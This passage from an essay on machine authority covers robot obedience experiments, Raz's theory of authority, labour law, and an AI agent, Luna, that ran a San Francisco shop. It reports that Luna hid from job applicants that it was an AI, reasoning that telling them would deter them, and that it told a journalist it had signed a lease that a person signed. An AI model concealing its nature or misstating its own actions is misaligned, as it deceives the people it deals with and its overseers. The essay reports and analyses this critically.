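The robot Pepper controlled the money in both roles. According to the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, every participant did the set of tasks twice, once with Pepper offering money for correct answers and once with it imposing penalties for wrong ones. The gap between 60% and the lower figures therefore came from the role, and it doesn't show, as is sometimes claimed, that a friendly robot persuades more than one that controls people's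 money.

Saunderson thinks the robot experimenter lacked legitimacy. He argues that people accept an authority when they share an identity and goals with it and trust it to help reach those goals, and most participants had probably never met a social robot. This view of authority is close to Tyler and Lind's relational model. He also suggests that men felt threatened by a robot in charge, though he admits this is speculative. The difference between men and women under the robot experimenter is based on only sixteen people.

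The results of the two studies are broadly consistent. Cao and colleagues found that people comply more with justified power than with unjustified power. Saunderson and Nejat gave Pepper the title of experimenter without justifying it, and people resisted. Cao and colleagues would predict this resistance, since their participants also thought less of a robot leader when left to judge for themselves.

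The two teams also measured different things. Pepper offered suggestions, so the experiment tested advice more than orders. Participants could reasonably wonder whether a hint was part of the test when it came from an examiner who fined them for wrong answers, but they would have no such reason to doubt a helper's hint.

The helper may even have had the stronger backing, because a human researcher had introduced it and told participants what it was for, while the robot experimenter had to justify its own role. An experiment could separate these explanations by having a human researcher appoint Pepper as the experimenter, explain why, and then leave. If people still preferred the helper, that would weaken Cao and colleagues' account, because a good justification would not have been enough.

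Saunderson advises designers to present robots as collaborators rather than bosses. That seems sensible for a robot that reminds people to take their medicine. It helps less when a robot draws up a work rota, because somebody has to work on Christmas Day even if everyone rejects the robot's suggestion.

#### Paying and punishing

Saunderson and Nejat also found that Pepper persuaded people more when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties. They attribute this to how people weigh risks. Another possible reason is that rewarding someone requires less authority than punishing them. For example, a stranger may offer you £20 to dig his garden, but he has no right to fine you for refusing.

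*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites a finding by Jois and Wagner that people were less likely to comply with punishments administered by a robot, and might not accept its authority to punish. In *Humans' Assessment of Robots as Moral Regulators*, Kim and Phillips (2021) predict, but do not show, that the perceived fairness of a robot's punishments affects how people respond to the robot.

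An employer could conclude from this that software should hand out bonuses and a person should give warnings, though withholding a bonus is also a punishment if it is large enough that staff depend on it.

### Can a robot look authoritative by itself?

Most of the robots that people have obeyed in laboratories had been put in charge by a recognised person or organisation. In the studies where robots kept people working at tedious tasks, for example, a human researcher had first introduced the robot as the experimenter. An android built to look like a famous professor got people to shred documents, but only if they already knew of the professor's achievements and found the robot credible.

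In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025), Chang, Rea and colleagues tried to make a robot that seemed worth obeying because of how it behaved, without borrowing authority from a person or an organisation and without scaring anybody. In Wizard-of-Oz experiments, hidden operators try to keep a robot from seeming too clever or too human. Chang and colleagues interviewed 11 researchers about how they did this, then built a robot that did the opposite.

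The robot held open-ended conversations, paused for anywhere from half a second to five seconds before answering, moved at uneven speeds, and commented on what a visitor was doing even when the robot's back was turned. The researchers expected people to suspect advanced AI or a hidden human, and to respect the robot more in either case.

They showed people in Taiwan videos of a Pepper robot guiding a visitor round a history museum, and analysed the responses of the 942 who passed the attention checks. About half saw this robot, and the rest saw one that gave short, prompt answers, moved steadily and looked at whatever it was commenting on. Participants imagined being the visitor and decided whether to grant each of four requests: fill in a questionnaire, walk the robot to its charger, donate 1,000 yen to robot research, and listen to an advertisement. If they agreed to a request, they watched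 a 30-second video of the visitor doing it. If they refused, the video lasted 4 seconds.

| | Robot with the new behaviours | Ordinary robot |
|---|---|---|
| Requests granted, out of four | 3.53 | 3.42 |
| Sense of "an authority in the room", out of 7 | 3.87 | 4.09 |
| Agreed to walk the robot to its charger | 329 of 470 | 315 of 472 |
| Agreed to listen to the advertisement | 464 of 470 | 432 of 472 |

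Compliance went up and perceived authority went down, but both differences are tiny, and the one in compliance only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). The compliance figures are also slightly inconsistent. Chang and colleagues' counts for the separate requests imply averages of 3.66 and 3.54, although the gap between the robots is about the same.

Within each group, people who felt more strongly that an authority was present agreed to more requests. So authority seemed to encourage compliance, but something else about the new robot must have encouraged it more. Chang and colleagues favour the explanation that participants answered the authority question with the museum or the researchers in mind, so their answers didn't capture the kind of authority the robot's behaviour conveyed. They also consider a simpler explanation, that people liked the robot that could hold a conversation.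 This seems more plausible, because participants called the ordinary robot cold and rigid, and the new one did no better on perceived authority, ability or the suspicion that a person was controlling it. It would also fit Saunderson and Nejat's finding that people responded better to Pepper as a helper.

Nearly everyone agreed to three of the four requests, including the donation, which cost them nothing because the visitor in the video paid. The robot also asked questions ("Would you like to fill out a questionnaire about the museum?") rather than giving orders, and most participants wrote that they had the right to decide for themselves whether or not the robot had authority. So the experiment shows how to make people more agreeable towards a robot, but not how to give a robot the authority to issue orders.

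A few participants did think the robot had authority. One explained that it "represented the museum", and another that it represented a real human, although the experiment was designed to leave out institutional backing.

#### A bank's name on the advice

If people look for an institution behind a machine, naming a different institution should change how they respond to the same message. Jonaityte (2026), in *Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice*, designed an experiment with 403 people to test this. All participants get the same recommendation for dividing money between cash, bonds and shares, but some are told it comes from a bank's system and others that it comes from an independent provider's. They then set their own portfolio with sliders, and the distance between their choice and the recommendation shows how closely they followed it.

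Jonaityte predicts that people will follow the independent provider's advice less closely than a bank's, because a bank seems more accountable and has a reputation to lose. The results in the February 2026 draft are simulated placeholders, so the prediction is still untested. Even a positive result would be about advice rather than orders, in an area where people may have strong views and some especially distrust banks.

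The pooled analysis of Milgram's experiments found no reliable effect of Yale's prestige, which is a reason not to expect too much from a famous name. A named person responsible for the machine may matter more. In the SKEMA interview, Pitardi advises companies to pair robots with humans in jobs that involve getting people to comply, because human oversight can offset the feeling of unfair treatment.

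### When knowing better gives a right to be obeyed

The experiments are about perceived legitimacy, which someone can have without rightful authority. Whether a machine could have rightful authority is a philosophical question. The most influential theory of when anyone has it comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who set it out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and revised it in 2006. He called it the service conception because it holds that an authority's job is to serve the people it governs by helping them do what they already have reason to do.

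The theory has three parts. Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people receiving them. Under the normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would probably comply better with those reasons by following A's directives than by deciding alone. Under the pre-emption thesis, a directive from such an authority replaces some of B's own reasons, so B shouldn't weigh it as just one more consideration.

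Raz's example was an arbitrator. Two people who can't agree ask a third to settle the matter, and she decides based on the arguments that already applied to them. Once she has decided, they can't use those arguments as a reason to ignore her decision. If they could, asking her would have been pointless.

Now suppose the care home buys a program that tells carers when to turn bedridden residents, who get pressure sores if they lie in one position for too long. Maria already has a duty to prevent the sores, so the program's instructions are based on reasons that already apply to her. Suppose also that the program is right about whether someone needs turning 95 times out of 100, Maria is right 80 times, and their mistakes are unrelated.

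Maria and the program will disagree about 23 times in 100. The program will be right in 19 of those cases and Maria in 4. If she always follows the program, she'll be right 95 times. If she overrules it in half of the disagreements, on hunches no better than chance, she'll be right about 88 times. She can beat the program only by picking out the cases where it is wrong. This is the practical argument for pre-emption, since someone who keeps reopening the question loses much of the benefit of an authority that knows better.

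Raz didn't think that this required blind obedience. He distinguished great mistakes from clear ones with the example of adding thirty numbers. The total could be wrong by thousands without anybody noticing until they redid the sum. But if only one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is obviously wrong, even if it is only slightly out. People can reject an authority's clear mistakes without redoing its work. If the program tells Maria to turn a resident who went to hospital that morning, she can tell that it is wrong without being better than the program at predicting sores. If she caught all four of its mistakes this way, she'd be right 99 times.

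On this theory a machine could be a rightful authority, because the normal justification thesis requires that following the directives helps, not that their source has a mind. Its authority would vary by person and subject. Raz thought that a government might have authority over most people on the safety of medicines but not over an expert pharmacologist. Likewise, the program might have authority over a new carer on pressure sores but not over a nurse who has treated them for thirty years, and it would have no authority over either of them about Christmas.

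#### Whose reasons, and who can check them?

Raz's dependence thesis rules out authority for much of what workplace software does. A delivery app may be better than any courier at finding the route that makes the company the most money, but that gives the app no authority over the courier unless the courier has reason to make the company money. A contract may provide some such reason, but it probably doesn't cover riding up a dangerous hill to save the firm a few pence.

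In 2006 Raz added that the matter must be one on which it is better to get the right answer than to decide for oneself. Even if a program could predict better than Maria which of two men would make her happier, she would still be entitled to choose her own husband. The condition does little to protect her freedom to decide when to turn the bedridden residents, since it matters more that they are turned at the right time than that she uses her own judgement.

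He also argued that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because they can't reliably benefit from it otherwise. This condition is hard for a machine to meet. If the company that sells the turning program won't publish its error rate, or tested it only on residents unlike Maria's, she has no good basis for trusting it. The program could then lack rightful authority even if it makes better decisions than the carers.

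#### "What makes you boss?"

The political philosopher David Estlund thinks that theories like Raz's move too quickly from knowledge to power, a mistake he calls the expert/boss fallacy. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he wrote that people can reply to an expert who wants to rule them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He holds that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. The same objection applies to a machine when staff can reasonably dispute the measure by which it does better. For example, two carers might agree on what counts as a pressure sore but disagree about how to share Christmas shifts fairly.

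The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall makes a related objection about standing. He argues that to have authority over someone is to be able to demand something of them and hold them responsible if they don't do it. A driver who ignores an excellent satnav is foolish, but she hasn't wronged it, and it would be absurd for the satnav to resent or forgive her. Being better at finding the way gives the satnav's directions weight as advice, but on Darwall's view no amount of accuracy makes them orders.

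A defender of Raz can reply that Maria owes her duty to the residents, not to the program. If she ignores its instructions and a resident gets a sore, she has wronged the resident. The program's directive specifies what her duty requires tonight. This reply seems to work for the turning program, because she already has a duty to the residents. It works badly for the satnav, and worse for an app that invents targets, because there may be no prior duty for the directive to make more precise.

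Other critics object that Raz's test leaves out procedure. Scott Hershovitz argued in 2003 that the test covers only the results of a government's decisions, while legitimacy also depends on how the government makes them. People under a wise dictator may do better by obeying, but they still have a complaint about having no say. John Danaher extended this kind of worry to software in a 2016 paper on "algocracy", his word for rule by algorithms. He argued that if the people affected by an algorithm's decisions can neither take part in them nor understand them, the decisions may lack legitimacy even if they are better than those of human officials.

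These objections are strongest for governments and weaker for a care home, which people can leave (though not always easily) and which nobody expects to run as a democracy. The objections show that Maria may have good reason to follow the turning program without its being in charge of her, just as a pilot has good reason to follow an altimeter.

#### Borrowed authority

Drivers normally have a duty to stop at a red light because a public authority put it there. The light itself has no standing to demand anything, can't be held accountable and is no better than the driver at detecting whether a car is coming. If a prankster sets up an identical light on a country lane, drivers may stop at it, but they have no duty to.

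Appointment can do the same for a program. Several Christmas rotas would do, so being better at finding a right answer can't give the program much authority over who works. The care home needs everybody to follow the same rota, and the program's rota counts because the managers, who are entitled to set shifts, have said so. Darwall's objection then loses much of its force, since a carer who doesn't turn up is letting down the managers and her colleagues.

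A traffic light gives only the orders that people in a roads department settled in advance, but a language-model manager can give an order that nobody at the company has thought of, let alone approved. Appointing the program authorizes such an order only if the managers had the right to give it themselves and to delegate that decision. The deputy manager can't order Maria to work through a legal rest break, so she can't authorize a program to do it. This holds even if the program is usually right about staffing, because the limit on Maria's hours is a legal rule, which better predictions don't change.

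## Who answers for an AI manager's orders

A few people already take orders from a language-model manager. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco and put an agent named Luna in charge. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude language models. In August, Andon Labs dismissed one of the shop's workers on Luna's recommendation. The company said that, as far as it knew, no AI boss had fired anyone before.

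NBC News's *AI is the boss at this retail store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave its agent, Luna, a credit card, a budget of $100,000, and instructions to find staff and to choose and order stock. Luna picked the goods, haggled with suppliers, arranged rubbish collection and wrote the job advert. It received more than 100 applications, interviewed about 20 people and hired two. When the shop opened, it could also view still images from a security camera. People at Andon Labs opened its bank and email accounts and kept approving its larger purchases. One of them signed the lease, although Luna told NBC by email that it had signed it itself.

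The workers' contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. According to Fortune (2026), the company promised at launch that nobody's livelihood depended on an AI's judgement alone, then added, "For now." Luna's authority therefore comes from an employer that is entitled to set shifts and discipline people for lateness. *On Running a Real Business*, an archived post in Luna's name, says Andon Labs gave it "real employees, real consequences", but the consequences can't fall on Luna, which has no wages to lose and can't be sued.

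Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the company behind it. Most of what anyone knows about Luna's decisions comes from that company, and the shop had hired only three people before the dismissal. So the case can show how an AI manager goes wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

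### Not telling applicants

Luna interviewed people by video call with its camera off, and told them it was an AI only if they asked. When someone at Andon Labs asked why, it replied that the information "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Several applicants were wary anyway, and one couldn't understand why the interviewer wouldn't show its face. Luna offered some people work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

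Luna said it kept quiet because it expected the truth to put applicants off. Applicants have good reason to want to know a fact that would change their minds before they accept a job. This is the best reply to the argument that Luna's silence was no worse than failing to mention that the boss is new to retail. That argument relies on the fact that employers don't usually have to tell applicants much about their future manager and can replace that manager the week after somebody starts.

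An AI that doesn't disclose that it is an AI can also gain undeserved legitimacy. In the robot-court and police-chat experiments, people rated the same conduct as fairer when they thought a human was responsible, so an AI that applicants take for a human gets the higher rating. It may lose more than it gained when they find out, as it did with the artist who painted the shop's mural. The artist hadn't known at first that the client was an AI, and told NBC that the experience "felt a bit like a scam". The artist finished the job but asked NBC for anonymity, fearing that Luna might retaliate.

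The law on this kind of disclosure is patchy. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from August 2026, requires companies that build AI systems meant to deal directly with people to make sure those people know they're dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell staff and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. California, where the shop is, has had a law since 2019 against using undisclosed bots to deceive people online, but it covers attempts to sell things or influence votes, and a job interview doesn't obviously count as either.

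### Rules and requests

Soon after the shop opened, the camera showed an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, so Luna tightened the phone rules in the staff handbook it had written. "We saw that, and thought, wow, it feels dystopian," Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told NBC.

A human shopkeeper who walked in at the same moment might have made the same rule, but she might also have asked what the employee was doing. A still image can't show whether somebody is bored, checking on a sick child, or answering a message from Luna, which deals with people mostly in writing. Although the new rule applied to everybody, the employee whose behaviour prompted it apparently had no chance to explain. Shop cameras are common, but staff normally expect someone to look at the pictures after a theft, not to base rules on them.

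Luna and Mona, a second agent that runs Andon Labs's café in Stockholm, approved all 26 of the leave requests they received from staff. The count comes from TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises a detailed account of Andon Labs's own reports. According to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, Luna granted days off even when the shop had to close as a result, and offered to lend an employee money.

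Approving every request is the reverse of token voice, where nothing people say changes the decision, but it isn't good listening either. An agent that does this has no need to consider anyone's reasons, so a worker with a dying parent gets the same answer as one who wants a long weekend. This does little harm in a boutique that can shut for a day. In a care home, somebody would have to cover the shift, probably a colleague who hadn't asked for time off.

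Luna was less considerate when it took the initiative. During the shop's setup, it booked an internet installation for 8 a.m. on a Sunday and only then asked Leah Stamm, an Andon Labs employee, to be there. The day after the opening, it lost the rota and emailed all the staff asking whether somebody could come in. It also approved a seven-day run of shifts that may have broken California's labour law. None of this looks like contempt for the staff, but respect in Tyler's sense includes people's rights as well as manners. An agent that replies "no worries" to everyone can still lose track of the hours they are legally allowed to work.

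The Stockholm staff also had to correct their manager. Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), says Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame". They evidently felt safe mocking their boss in public, which fits Wang, Sun and colleagues' finding that people expect less retaliation from an algorithm than from a human manager.

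### Late for 17 shifts out of 23

Under Luna's handbook, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal.

One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. According to TechFeed, the worker also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass.

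Andon Labs said the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. An agent like Luna works from the text in front of it and from notes it has to look up. If nothing prompts it to look up a rule, the rule has no effect, even if the agent wrote it. The agent also tends to respond to the latest message, and an apology for being late is easy to accept.

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna found its rules and proposed a verbal warning. People at Andon Labs pointed out that there had already been several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna then reviewed the whole history and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the misuse of the card, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It offered a final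 written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative, and advised that a person should break the news in a conversation. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

#### Had anyone warned the worker?

News reports give different impressions of how Luna handled the lateness. The Star describes Luna as lenient, routinely forgiving it until the company stepped in. The Next Web and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* both report months of progressive warnings and extra training. The Ynetnews article relays reporting from TIME, where Perrigo (2026) covered the dismissal in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*.

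The worker had almost certainly received a warning. Andon Labs's staff cited the written one when they corrected Luna, and Luna dropped its first proposal because of it. But the accounts are consistent, because Luna never followed the steps in its handbook. It ignored most of the late arrivals, the warnings it gave had no consequences, and it overlooked them when making its decision until somebody mentioned them. Andon Labs had earlier reported that Luna and Mona issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. That count probably dates from before the written warning or covers only what the agents did without prompting.

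So the worker knew lateness was a problem but could reasonably have thought the rule was no longer enforced, since eleven late arrivals had passed without comment. A careful manager who wants to revive a rule she has stopped enforcing tells people she will enforce it from now on, and counts only violations after that. Luna's alternative of giving the worker two weeks to improve would have done roughly that. But 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts is a very bad record, and Petersson said a human manager would have acted much earlier.

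The accounts of the decision mention records, prompts and a review, but no hearing where the worker could answer the full list of complaints before Luna made its recommendation. This is the clearest example in the case of the worker being denied a say. Richard Bentley had the same complaint about Cambridge, which took away his degrees without hearing him.

#### Would another model have decided the same?

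Andon Labs replayed the situation three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. After someone on social media guessed that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a reputation for flattering its users, would have kept the worker on, Andon Labs tested that model too. It chose dismissal in only 20% of runs.

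The worker's job therefore depended partly on which model the employer had chosen. Human managers differ just as much, but an employer can't pick a stricter one who is otherwise similar and put them in charge of every branch overnight. Petersson worries that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", according to The Star.

The replays also show that AI managers have an advantage over human ones, because their decisions can be rerun. With an agent's logs, an auditor could put it back in the same situation 21 times to see whether it would fire the same person, and could change the worker's name or sex to see whether the recommendation changed. But the employer holds the logs. De Stefano (2025), a labour lawyer, argues that algorithmic systems tend to enlarge employers' powers by embedding them in processes that are hard to scrutinise or contest. Andon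 Labs published a great deal about this decision because publicity is part of its business, but an ordinary chain of shops would have little reason to.

#### Who fired the worker?

Andon Labs says an AI boss, Luna, made the decision, but the company's own account makes that doubtful. People chose the worker and the timing, told Luna which document to look for, and asked it a leading question. They corrected its first proposal, which was too mild, then approved and delivered the result. A human manager who got that much help from head office could fairly claim that head office had made the decision.

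Luna did contribute to the dismissal, since it assembled the case and might have stuck to the milder option. Ynetnews reports that people at the company step in only when Luna's decision is illegal or unethical. If the reviewers applied that test, they checked whether the dismissal was allowed and left Luna to judge whether the worker deserved it. But Luna was considering dismissal because people had asked. Under an arrangement like this, each side can truthfully say that the other did most of the deciding.

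Luna's next decision shows how much depended on the people overseeing it. It recommended an applicant for the vacancy despite several warning signs, as did all 21 replays on other models. When the models were reminded of what the dismissed worker had done, 18 of the 21 replays recommended checking references first. Luna couldn't reach any of the applicant's referees, but it ran a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring the applicant. Andon Labs then required at least one successful reference, and the applicant didn't get the job.

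The public record of the dismissal hardly mentions the worker's loss. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, counts the case as an incident because of the financial harm to the store. Ynetnews puts the shop's balance at $61,200, down from $100,000. (The Hustle has the shop losing $62,000, probably because it mistook the remaining balance for the loss.)

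### What the employees said

Felix Johnson, one of the first two people Luna hired, told NBC at the opening that he had been "quite impressed, a little jarred and very surprised" after his interview. He said he knew an AI was watching, but it was "not that bad, at least not yet."

On the weekend after the news of the dismissal, an employee who had worked there since the start told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had, partly because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled him, since he found the former colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He was more bothered that Luna couldn't make the shop profitable. But Ynetnews reports that people who worked under the system called having an algorithmic boss "nauseating" and "disgusting".

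These could be different people, or people talking about different things. Someone can find a job easy and still be disgusted by the idea of an AI deciding whether they keep it. The man at the counter was also still on Andon Labs's payroll when he spoke. The staff is too small to show a typical reaction.

This employee called Luna a "non-entity" even though it had just caused a colleague to lose their job, which suggests that he complied with the job's demands without accepting Luna as an authority. He had little need to accept it, because Andon Labs guaranteed his pay and Luna seldom insisted on anything. The experiments on robot leaders found that people resist a machine whose power nobody has justified, but staff have little to resist in a manager that approves every request. If Luna had enforced its handbook from the first week, his opinion of it might have been quite different, and more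 informative.

The workers also had trouble when the AI manager was unavailable. In June, two doctors tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but the employee on duty couldn't take cash or cards because nobody had authorised it. Staff with an AI manager need to know who else can give them orders or permission.

### The human decision in European law

The oldest relevant protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as losing a job. The exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract, but a company relying on that exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

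The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its reach depends on how courts read that word. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whom Uber had cut off from its app over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role was not much more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. The EU's Court of Justice went further that year in a case about credit scores, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it relies on it heavily. On that reasoning, an AI agent's recommendation to dismiss someone could also count as an automated decision, even if a person signs the dismissal letter.

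The people at Andon Labs would probably pass this test. They knew the worker's history, could refuse the recommendation and corrected the agent's mistakes. A manager who approved forty such recommendations in an afternoon, checking only that each was lawful, would be much more like Uber's reviewers.

Workers can also ask for an explanation. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that a company must describe, in terms the person can follow, the procedure and principles it actually applied. That is harder with a language model than with a points system. Luna gave a clear list of reasons, but a language model generates its stated reasons as more text, and they may not match what produced the recommendation. The replays suggest a sensible substitute: showing what the system recommends when the facts change.

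In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that companies could rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. The safeguards would remain, but fully automated decisions would become easier to justify.

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) is much stricter. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers, including those who are self-employed. The rules on automated management have several parts:

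- Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them.
- Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract must come from a human being.
- The people who oversee the systems must have the competence and authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.
- Workers can get an explanation from a human contact, and written reasons if the platform suspends them, ends their contract or refuses to pay them.
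- If a worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, it must put it right or pay compensation.

The protection against punishment addresses a weakness of human review, since a reviewer whose boss measures how quickly she clears cases has a strong reason to agree with the software. The fifth rule comes close to a legal version of voice, because someone who can change the outcome must give a real answer to an objection.

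Each member state has to write this directive into its own law, and the deadline was 2 December 2026. Whether a rider can enforce these rights depends on what their country has enacted. Courts have yet to settle how much thought a person must give a decision before it counts as a human one.

None of this would help a barista at the Stockholm café, because the café isn't a platform that organises work at customers' request. Its staff have to rely on the GDPR and on Swedish employment law, which lets employers dismiss permanent staff only for objective reasons. Swedish labour inspectors looked into the café, and Fortune reports that it passed. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workers in general, which would cover the café's staff if they became law.

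### What an American worker can demand

The worker in San Francisco had fewer rights. Employment in California is normally "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal, such as race or retaliation. US states have been trying to add rules for automated decisions. According to Fortune (2025), Colorado had already passed a law and California was still working on one, but a proposed federal moratorium threatened both.

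| State measure | What it asks of employers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | As first passed: explain an AI-assisted decision that goes against someone, and offer an appeal to a human where feasible | Legislators moved its start from February to June 2026 while they argued over a rewrite |
| California's "No Robo Bosses" bill (SB 7) | Don't rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
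| California privacy regulations | Larger businesses must give notice, and in many cases an opt-out or an appeal, when software replaces human judgement in major job decisions | Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply |
| Illinois Human Rights Act amendment | Tell people about AI in job decisions, and don't use it in a way that discriminates | In force since 1 January 2026 |

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more exactly than the GDPR does. The person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A deputy manager who can overrule a program's decisions but never reads the reasons given for them would fail the second requirement. This is a better standard than a human's mere presence, which was enough to close the fairness gap in the "human-washing" experiment.

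Most American cases so far concern hiring. *From Hire to Fire*, in a University of Miami law review, describes Mobley v. Workday, in which a man over forty sued a maker of recruitment software after more than 100 rejections. He alleged that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability, and the court let the case go ahead as a nationwide collective action. The article adds that AI-based firing can also lead to claims for wrongful termination. Those claims still require an unlawful reason for the firing, so firing someone for being late to 17 shifts would not qualify.

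A California law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed or used an AI system from defending such a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. So Andon Labs answers for Luna's orders in court, even if Luna made the decision. But the law only determines who is liable if the dismissal was unlawful, and gives the worker no right to a hearing, explanation or review. Andon Labs published a long account of its reasons, though it had no general duty to give them to the worker it dismissed.

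## Orders to keep going: obedience experiments with robots

Luna gave its staff little to resist, but psychologists and roboticists have built much more insistent machines. Since 2013, several teams have replaced Milgram's experimenter with a robot or an on-screen character that urged people to continue after they asked to stop. Most of the teams used boring or embarrassing tasks instead of electric shocks, so participants felt pressure to continue without believing that they were hurting anyone.

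### Eighty minutes with Jim

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports one of the earliest of these experiments, run at the University of Manitoba in Canada. Two of the researchers, James Young and Derek Cormier, later described it in *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014).

A volunteer heard that the laboratory needed large numbers of examples for a machine-learning system. The main job was to rename picture files by hand, changing the extensions from .jpg to .png. The researchers said twice aloud and once in writing that the volunteer could leave at any time. The volunteer then sat down at a computer, with an experimenter called Jim at another desk.

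Jim was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half of the volunteers and a NAO robot for the rest. The NAO, a humanoid 58 cm tall with a childlike voice, sat upright on the desk and looked around the room.

The batches grew from 10 files to 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and nobody had told the volunteers how many batches to expect. Renaming all 6,660 files at one per second would have taken nearly two hours, so volunteers could only quit or keep going until the researchers stopped the session at 80 minutes. CTV News' *Would you take orders from a robot?* describes a video in which visibly frustrated people argue with the robot as it announces the batch of 5,000.

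When a volunteer tried to quit, Jim said, "Please continue. We need more data." If the volunteer kept objecting, Jim said that they hadn't collected enough data yet, then that it was essential to continue, and finally that the experiment required it. A fifth objection ended the session. If a volunteer went back to work, Jim started again with the first reply the next time they tried to quit.

These prods are gentler than Milgram's. The first two give a reason for continuing, and Haslam and Reicher think Milgram's participants continued because of appeals to a purpose. Milgram's final prod told participants they had no other choice, which would have sounded absurd to people who had just heard three times that they could leave.

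Of the volunteers working for the man, 86% stayed for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% of those working for the robot. Young and Cormier had expected people to ignore the robot, but volunteers argued with it, offered it compromises and tried to reason with it. Many kept renaming files despite their objections. Some obeyed the robot even though they thought it had broken down.

Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* adds that people asked the robot whether it could dance and complained to it more crudely than to the man, sometimes swearing. It also reports that 76% considered the robot a legitimate authority but found it hard to explain why.

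More people accepted the robot's authority than obeyed it to the end. These results are consistent because the researchers who put the robot in charge had also told volunteers they could leave. A volunteer who walked out after half an hour disobeyed Jim but did what the briefing allowed.

The robot also had an advantage over the man, because someone who believed they were helping to test a clever robot had a reason to stay and see what it would say next. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, the researchers explained the robot's presence by saying that they were helping the engineering department to test its artificial intelligence. An operator hidden in the next room chose the robot's words and gestures, and a blinking light on its chest disguised the operator's delays as "thinking time".

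Milgram also ran a version in which participants chose the shock level themselves, but this experiment had no equivalent group that renamed files without Jim. So we don't know how many people would have stayed for 80 minutes out of politeness, or because they had set aside the afternoon.

The groups were small too. The percentages match 12 of 14 people obeying the man and 6 of 13 obeying the robot. With those numbers, the 95% confidence interval for the 40-point gap (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 4 points to 65. The man probably got more obedience, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

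#### A vacuum cleaner and a server

Perhaps people would obey a different machine more readily than a child-sized humanoid. *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young, 2015) tested the NAO, a disc-shaped robot of the kind that vacuums floors, and a computer server that made sounds and flashed lights. Of 32 participants, 44% obeyed to the end.

*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) combines these experiments with the original one. Obedience was 46% for the NAO, 38% for the disc, 50% for the server and 86% for the man. The figures for the NAO and the man match the 2013 ones exactly, so they probably come from the same participants rather than a replication.

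Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no effect of the robot's body on obedience. They also found no difference in obedience between a robot that seemed to run itself and one under remote control, although people protested less to the autonomous one. The team suggests that obedience depends on whether people see the machine as having authority, whatever it looks like. That is plausible, but the gap between 38% and 50% in groups this size is one or two people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

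### Working harder for a person

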